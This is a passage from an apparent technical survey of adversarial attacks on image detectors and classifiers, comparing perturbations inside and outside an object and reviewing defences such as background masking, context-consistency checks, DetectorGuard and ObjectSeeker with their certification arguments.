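Of the 92 cars that the whole-image attack hid, the outside-only attack hid 61 and the inside-only attack hid 48. Suppose that both of these attacks hid 35 of the cars, the outside-only attack alone hid 26, the inside-only attack alone hid 13, and neither hid 18. The attacks then differ only on the 39 cars that exactly one of them hid. If each attack were equally likely to be the one that worked, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 13 would occur about 5% of the time, so the evidence that the surroundings matter more than the car is weak.

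The outside-only attack also did more damage to the rest of the output. Suppose that 14 of its 61 fully hidden cars came with such damage, compared with 2 of 48 for the inside-only attack. That leaves 47 and 46 cars hidden without such damage, so the two attacks are nearly equal by this measure.

In the equal-area test, the attack on the surroundings had as many pixels as the car and hid only 17 cars. So, pixel for pixel, the car has much more influence than the part of the street beside it, and the outside-only attack did well because it had far more pixels to change.

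Edge effects can't explain the background attack's success, because no attack could change the ring around the car, and 34 cars disappeared even with a 50-pixel gap. The fall to 12 at 100 pixels is harder to interpret, since a wider gap also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change. The equal-area runs at each distance would show how much of the fall is due to distance.

The number of starts also affects the comparison. Suppose the inside-only attack had hidden 47 cars after one start and the outside-only attack 44, and nine more starts raised those counts to 48 and 61. Someone who stopped after the first start would have concluded that the inside-only attack was slightly stronger. If the last three starts added no cars, the search has probably levelled off, though an attack using a different loss could still hide more.

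The 18 cars that neither constrained attack hid need to be retested with a larger perturbation budget before anyone concludes that the network combines evidence from both regions. If, for example, at least one constrained attack hides 11 of them at 8/255, then those 11 stayed detected mostly because the original budget was too small, and the other 7 remain unexplained.

Moving the cars to new streets affected 15 of them. If cutting out each car and pasting it back into its own street affected 3, the new street accounts for roughly 12 of the 15. The network therefore relies on the street for a minority of cars in ordinary use, even though an attacker who controls the street can fully hide most cars.

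The results show that changing only the surroundings by up to 4/255 was enough to hide 61 of the 100 cars, and that this influence reached at least 50 pixels. If the cars are a random sample of those the network can find, the true rate is probably between about 51% and 70%, and a better attack could only raise it. The results don't show that the network recognises cars mainly by their surroundings, or that the 12 cars the outside-only attack barely affected are safe.

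## What the two constraints mean for defences

A defender can limit how much a model uses an object's surroundings, or context, or use that context to check the model's output for the object. Limiting context makes it harder to hide a car by changing a distant wall, but it also removes evidence that may help the model in ordinary scenes, and an attacker can still perturb the car itself. A context check can expose a perturbed car, but only if the surroundings can be trusted. Tests of a defence that limits context should therefore still include the inside-only attack, and tests of a context check should include the outside-only attack.

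Some ways of limiting context reduce accuracy on clean images more than others. Narrowing YOLOv2's filters reduced it a lot, whereas Saha and colleagues' gradient penalty reduced it only a little but prevented just about half of the damage from the corner patch.

### Removing the background before classification

Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, set every background pixel to zero before classifying an image. The idea came from MNIST, where rounding each pixel to black or white makes a classifier much harder to attack. Rounding turns most perturbed background pixels back to black, and they suspected that this was why it helped.

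The tests used traffic signs and COCO objects from ten categories, cropped and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Removing the background left about 56% of the pixels in the COCO crops and 25% in the sign images. The attack was ten steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. It could change every pixel of the full images, but only the foreground pixels after the background was removed. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-19, a convolutional classifier.

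| Training | Images | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full | 79.5% | 2.3% | 98.0% | 18.7% |
| Ordinary | Background removed | 81.6% | 3.0% | 98.0% | 38.4% |
| Adversarial | Full | 61.5% | 30.8% | 89.5% | 55.3% |
| Adversarial | Background removed | 72.9% | 53.6% | 91.2% | 64.6% |

With ordinary training, removing the background hardly helped on COCO, because changing the object alone was enough to fool the classifier almost every time.

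It helped much more when combined with adversarial training. Some of the 23-point gain on COCO comes from better accuracy on clean images, but the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack also rose, from 50% to 74%. For signs, that share rose from 62% to 71%.

Part of the gain probably comes from giving the attacker fewer pixels to change. Vaishnavi and colleagues cite earlier theory in which robustness is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. By that rule, keeping 56% of the pixels should make a classifier about 1.3 times as robust, and keeping 25% should make it twice as robust. But with adversarial training, the gain was larger on COCO, where more pixels remained, so the number of pixels can't be the whole explanation.

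These results are a best case, because the experiment supplied the masks and the attacker could not alter them. A deployed system would need another model to produce the masks, and that model would have to process the whole image.

### Training a transformer to attend to the object

A vision transformer divides an image into small square tiles. (These are usually called "patches", but here a patch is always something an attacker adds.) Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, trained transformers to keep each tile's attention within the object that tile belongs to.

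The training target for each tile on an object is equal attention to all tiles of the same category and none to the rest. If a dog covers 40 tiles, each should receive a weight of 1/40. An extra term in the training loss measures how far the model's attention is from this target. Training requires object masks, but the finished model needs no masks or extra computation.

The published formula doesn't quite produce that target, because it applies softmax to a table of zeros and ones, and softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If 40 of an image's 196 tiles are on the dog, the formula would put about 59% of the weight on the other 156. The code may handle the zeros differently, since Trivedy and colleagues describe the target as zero outside the object.

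To test the method, they used Stable Diffusion to replace the backgrounds of 5,000 COCO photographs with oceans, deserts, forests, meadows and beaches. The models had to list the object categories in each picture. Mean average precision fell by 6.9 to 9.3 points for three ordinary transformers, but by only 2.2 to 3.0 points for the same designs trained with the extra loss. On the original photographs, the models trained with the extra loss scored about the same as the ordinary ones or up to a point higher, so a model can rely less on the background without becoming less accurate.

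However, nobody optimised those backgrounds to fool the model. The training discourages attention to the background but doesn't block it, so a perturbation might still draw much of the attention to a background tile. Trivedy and colleagues only speculate that their method helps against adversarial attacks.

### Discarding everything outside a selected region

The two-stage classifier by Aniraj and colleagues blocks attention to the background because its second transformer uses only the tiles that the first one selects. Many earlier methods instead mask features that the network has already computed from the whole image. Those features can contain information from the background even at positions on the object.

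In a test with 200 bird species, accuracy depended heavily on when the mask was applied. The classifiers learned from ordinary photographs and had to recognise birds on misleading backgrounds. With masks from a separately trained segmentation model, masking the input gave 88.8% accuracy and masking the later features gave 74.8%. The two-stage classifier, which learned its own masks from image labels alone, reached about 86%.

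A fine-tuned DINOv2 classifier with no mask scored 91.6% on ordinary bird photographs but 68.4% on the misleading backgrounds. The two-stage version scored 90.1% to 90.6% on the ordinary photographs, about one point lower, but about 18 points higher on the misleading backgrounds.

Making the mask all-or-nothing mattered less for accuracy. Accuracy on misleading backgrounds was 85.7% with soft masks, which give every tile some weight, and 86.1% with hard masks. But only a hard mask can guarantee that discarded tiles have no influence on the second transformer.

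### Attacking the selection

An attacker who controls the surroundings can instead target the first transformer, which still processes the whole image. The perturbation could make this transformer drop tiles that show the object, which would remove the evidence for it, or select perturbed background tiles, which would let the perturbation reach the second stage. Because the selection is all-or-nothing, a small change in a tile's score can add or remove the whole tile.

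Segmentation results suggest that this is a serious concern. Nakka and Salzmann's outside-only attack made networks with pooling or attention mislabel most of the pixels on movable objects. If such a network supplied the mask for removing the background, the defence could black out most of a car even though the attacker had changed none of the car's pixels.

The selection can also fail without an attacker. In one test, Aniraj and colleagues trained their model on photographs in which cats were mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. They set the first transformer to divide the object into eight parts, and one "part" consistently captured indoor furnishings. Removing that part by hand raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 78.8% to 81.7%.

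They also tried discarding any selected tile whose features were unusually far from those typical of its part. This raised accuracy on the misleading bird backgrounds by up to 1.1 points. The same filter might reject some perturbed background tiles, but an attacker who knew about it could try to give those tiles typical features. The attacker could also perturb the object's own tiles enough that the filter discarded them.

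A fair test would optimise a perturbation outside the object to reduce the share of the object's tiles that the first transformer selects. Plain gradients can't pass through an all-or-nothing choice, so an attack that relies on them might fail and make the defence look secure. But an attacker can use the same solution that Aniraj and colleagues used in training, which is to compute gradients as if the mask were soft. Their benchmarks replace or vary the background without optimising it, so they don't measure how easily someone could corrupt the selection.

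### Using context as a check

In *Connecting the Dots*, Li and colleagues left the detector as it was and added a system to judge whether each detection fits the scene. It works with Faster R-CNN as follows:

1. The detector proposes regions and labels each one.
2. A second network connects every region to the others and to the scene as a whole, and uses these connections to update each region's features.
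3. The system records each region's original features and the values that controlled the updates. Together, these form the region's context profile.
4. For each category, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) learns the profiles of unperturbed objects.
5. When the detector labels a new region, the autoencoder for that label tries to reconstruct the region's profile. A large error suggests an attack.

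For example, if a perturbed stop sign gets the label "speed limit", its profile may still include a crossing and a stop line, which the autoencoder for speed-limit signs reconstructs poorly. Another autoencoder learns the profiles of background regions, to detect objects that an attacker has hidden.

Li and colleagues tested digital perturbations confined to the target's bounding box and simulated stickers on the object's surface. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed region is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. ROC-AUC was above 0.95 in nine of twelve tests. For digital attacks that hid objects, it was 0.981 on PASCAL VOC and 0.984 on COCO. Digital attacks that made objects appear were the hardest to detect, at 0.869 and 0.886.

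Most of the success against hiding came from each region's original features rather than the explicit connections between regions. With those features alone, the system scored 0.976 for digital hiding on both datasets. The connections helped more with mislabelling on VOC, raising the score from 0.866 to 0.938. This comparison may understate the role of context, because the original features also contain information from the surroundings. Still, the result fits Yin and colleagues' observation that hiding a car rarely makes a street look inconsistent.

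A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many attacks when false alarms must be rare. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean regions, the system caught 54% of 1,000 perturbed stop signs. It caught 74% at a false alarm rate of 1% and 89% at 5%. Each image has many regions, so false alarms are more common per image than per region. Even at the 0.1% rate, about one image in twenty would have a false alarm if each had 50 clean regions and errors were independent.

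These tests don't cover an attacker who controls the surroundings. Li and colleagues let the attacker perturb only one object or background region, and assumed that nobody would attack the step that proposes regions. But the 2018 background attacks on Faster R-CNN targeted that step. If a perturbation outside a pedestrian stops the detector from proposing a region for them, the defence may have no region to check.

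The surroundings can also cause errors in the check. In one of the paper's examples, mislabelling a horse changed the context profile of a nearby person, and the system flagged the unaltered person. Li and colleagues say such false alarms were rare, but a perturbation designed to cause them might do so more often. Yin and colleagues later designed attacks that keep the context consistent, and most of those that fooled the detector also passed the check. Nakka and Salzmann's method for finding fooled pixels depends less on the scene being consistent, because it tests whether each pixel's features are typical of any class.

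### DetectorGuard: evidence that a patch cannot cancel

Xiang and Mittal (2021) proposed *DetectorGuard*, a defence that can certify individual objects against patches meant to hide them from a detector. They considered patches on the object ("over"), near it ("close") and farther away ("far"). Close and far patches are outside-only attacks, though with no limit on how much each pixel can change.

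DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates whether each location contains an object. If the second network detects an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alarm.

The proof depends on the second network's small receptive fields, each 33 pixels wide. If a patch is p pixels wide, the receptive fields are r pixels wide and neighbouring fields are s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

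$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features in each direction. Xiang and Mittal used a 32-pixel patch in an image 416 pixels wide, with fields about 8 pixels apart. The formula gives 64/8 = 8, so the patch can affect at most 64 of the 48 × 48 = 2,304 features, or under 3%.

The network also sets any negative evidence for an object to zero. An attacker can therefore erase the evidence in those 64 features, but cannot use them to cancel evidence from other features. If the remaining evidence is strong enough for every allowed patch position, the object is certified, which means DetectorGuard will either detect at least part of it or raise an alarm, whatever pattern the patch contains.

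DetectorGuard returns no boxes when it raises an alarm, so an attacker who can't hide a pedestrian unnoticed may still be able to block its output. With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, it also raised false alarms on 4.0% of clean VOC images and 1.6% of clean COCO images.

### ObjectSeeker: masking half the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies many more objects without using alarms. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the same with the sides reversed, which makes 120 masked images. If a patch is on a wall to the left of a pedestrian and one of the lines passes between them, blacking out everything to the left of that line removes the whole patch, so the attacker has no influence over what the detector finds on the right.

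The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size, shape or position. But the detector may find the same pedestrian in dozens of masked images, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicate boxes. It drops a box from a masked image if more than 60% of that box's area lies inside a box with the same label from the full image.

An attacker can exploit this step, because the patch is still visible in the full image and can create false boxes there. The proof has to allow for a false box that replaces a good one. Let b be the box from a masked image without the patch, g the object's true box, |·| the area and τ the 60% threshold. At least this share of the true box is then certain to be covered in the final output:

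$$\frac{\tau|b|-|b\setminus g|}{|g|}.$$

The term b∖g is the part of b that lies off the object. Suppose the true box has an area of 100 and the masked image gives a box b with an area of 60, of which 50 lies on the object and 10 off it. A false box can replace b only by covering more than 0.6 × 60 = 36 of its area. At most 10 of that can lie off the object, so the false box must cover more than 26% of the true box. The object is certified if this share exceeds a chosen minimum for every allowed patch position.

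In the main tests, Xiang and colleagues set this minimum to zero, so detecting any part of the object was enough. They used a square patch covering 1% of the image and counted it as over the object if any of it fell inside the object's box. A patch counted as far if it was separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's height and width, and patches in all other positions counted as close. The table gives the share of objects certified.

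| Detector and dataset | Defence | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | ObjectSeeker | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| YOLOR, VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| Swin, VOC | ObjectSeeker | 70.8% | 58.0% | 26.9% |
| Swin, VOC | DetectorGuard | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| YOLOR, COCO | ObjectSeeker | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| YOLOR, COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
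| Swin, COCO | ObjectSeeker | 37.5% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| Swin, COCO | DetectorGuard | 11.4% | 6.8% | 2.4% |

Xiang and colleagues report that DetectorGuard certified about 30% of VOC objects and 10% of COCO objects, even when the patch was far away. ObjectSeeker certified two to three times as many against far patches. These figures don't require the label to be correct, which DetectorGuard can't guarantee. When ObjectSeeker also had to guarantee the correct label, its results were 2.5 to 4.4 points lower.

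Both defences certified far fewer objects when the patch could be on the object, because a mask that removes such a patch also removes part of the object. For far and close patches, ObjectSeeker's results barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image. Masking half of the image removes small and large patches equally well, as long as a line separates the patch from enough of the object.

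Average precision on clean images fell by only about one point, but the detector has to run more than 120 times per image. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, Xiang and colleagues cut the delay to 40 milliseconds per VOC image.

### Why a low certified share is not a high attack success rate

ObjectSeeker certified 18.1% of COCO objects against over-patches with YOLOR. An attacker may not be able to hide all of the remaining 81.9%.

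An object counts as certified only if the defence is proven to work for every pattern at every position the test allows. A 32-pixel patch fits into a 416-pixel square image in 385 × 385 = 148,225 positions. A real attacker may be limited to the positions on one wall.

Some objects are also too small for the test to be reasonable, because the patch can cover them completely. Xiang and Mittal found that more than 15% of VOC objects and 44% of COCO objects were smaller than their patch. DetectorGuard did better on larger objects. It certified about 60% of dogs in VOC against close patches, compared with about 20% of all objects.

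The detector misses many of the uncertified objects even without an attack. The comparison used confidence thresholds at which the systems found 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects in clean images, so up to 40 of the 81.9 points could be ordinary misses.

The proof can fail even when no successful attack exists, because it allows for the worst possible false boxes, which real patches may be unable to produce. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 objects in clean images, a defence certifies 62 of those 80, and the best known attack hides 5 of the remaining 18. Attackers can then hide at least 5 of the 80 detected objects, because the best known attack already hides that many, and at most 18, because the other 62 are certified.

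### Perturbations that cover more than a patch

ObjectSeeker's guarantee doesn't apply to a small perturbation spread over the whole background. A vertical line through a pedestrian leaves some of the background above, below or beside the visible half, so no mask shows part of the pedestrian without also showing perturbed pixels. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a perturbation spread over the whole object, because any mask that removes all of the perturbation also removes the object. The proof therefore doesn't cover outside-only or inside-only attacks with a budget, such as those by Wong and colleagues on depth networks.

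A second patch makes certification harder. Xiang and colleagues combined pairs of masks to defend against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. On 200 VOC images, and checking only a sample of positions, they certified 51.7% of objects against patches far from the object, 24.6% against patches close to it and 5.1% against patches over it.

DetectorGuard's approach might also certify large objects against any change to their surroundings. Its second network has receptive fields 33 pixels wide, so a 100 × 100 pixel object contains about 8 × 8 = 64 features that don't depend on any pixel outside it. A perturbation outside the object, however large, can't change those features or cancel their evidence. If they alone provide enough evidence, the same reasoning would certify the object. Xiang and Mittal certified objects only against patches, so their results don't show how many could be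 certified against changes to the whole background. An object less than 33 pixels wide could not be certified this way, because every feature would also depend on the background.
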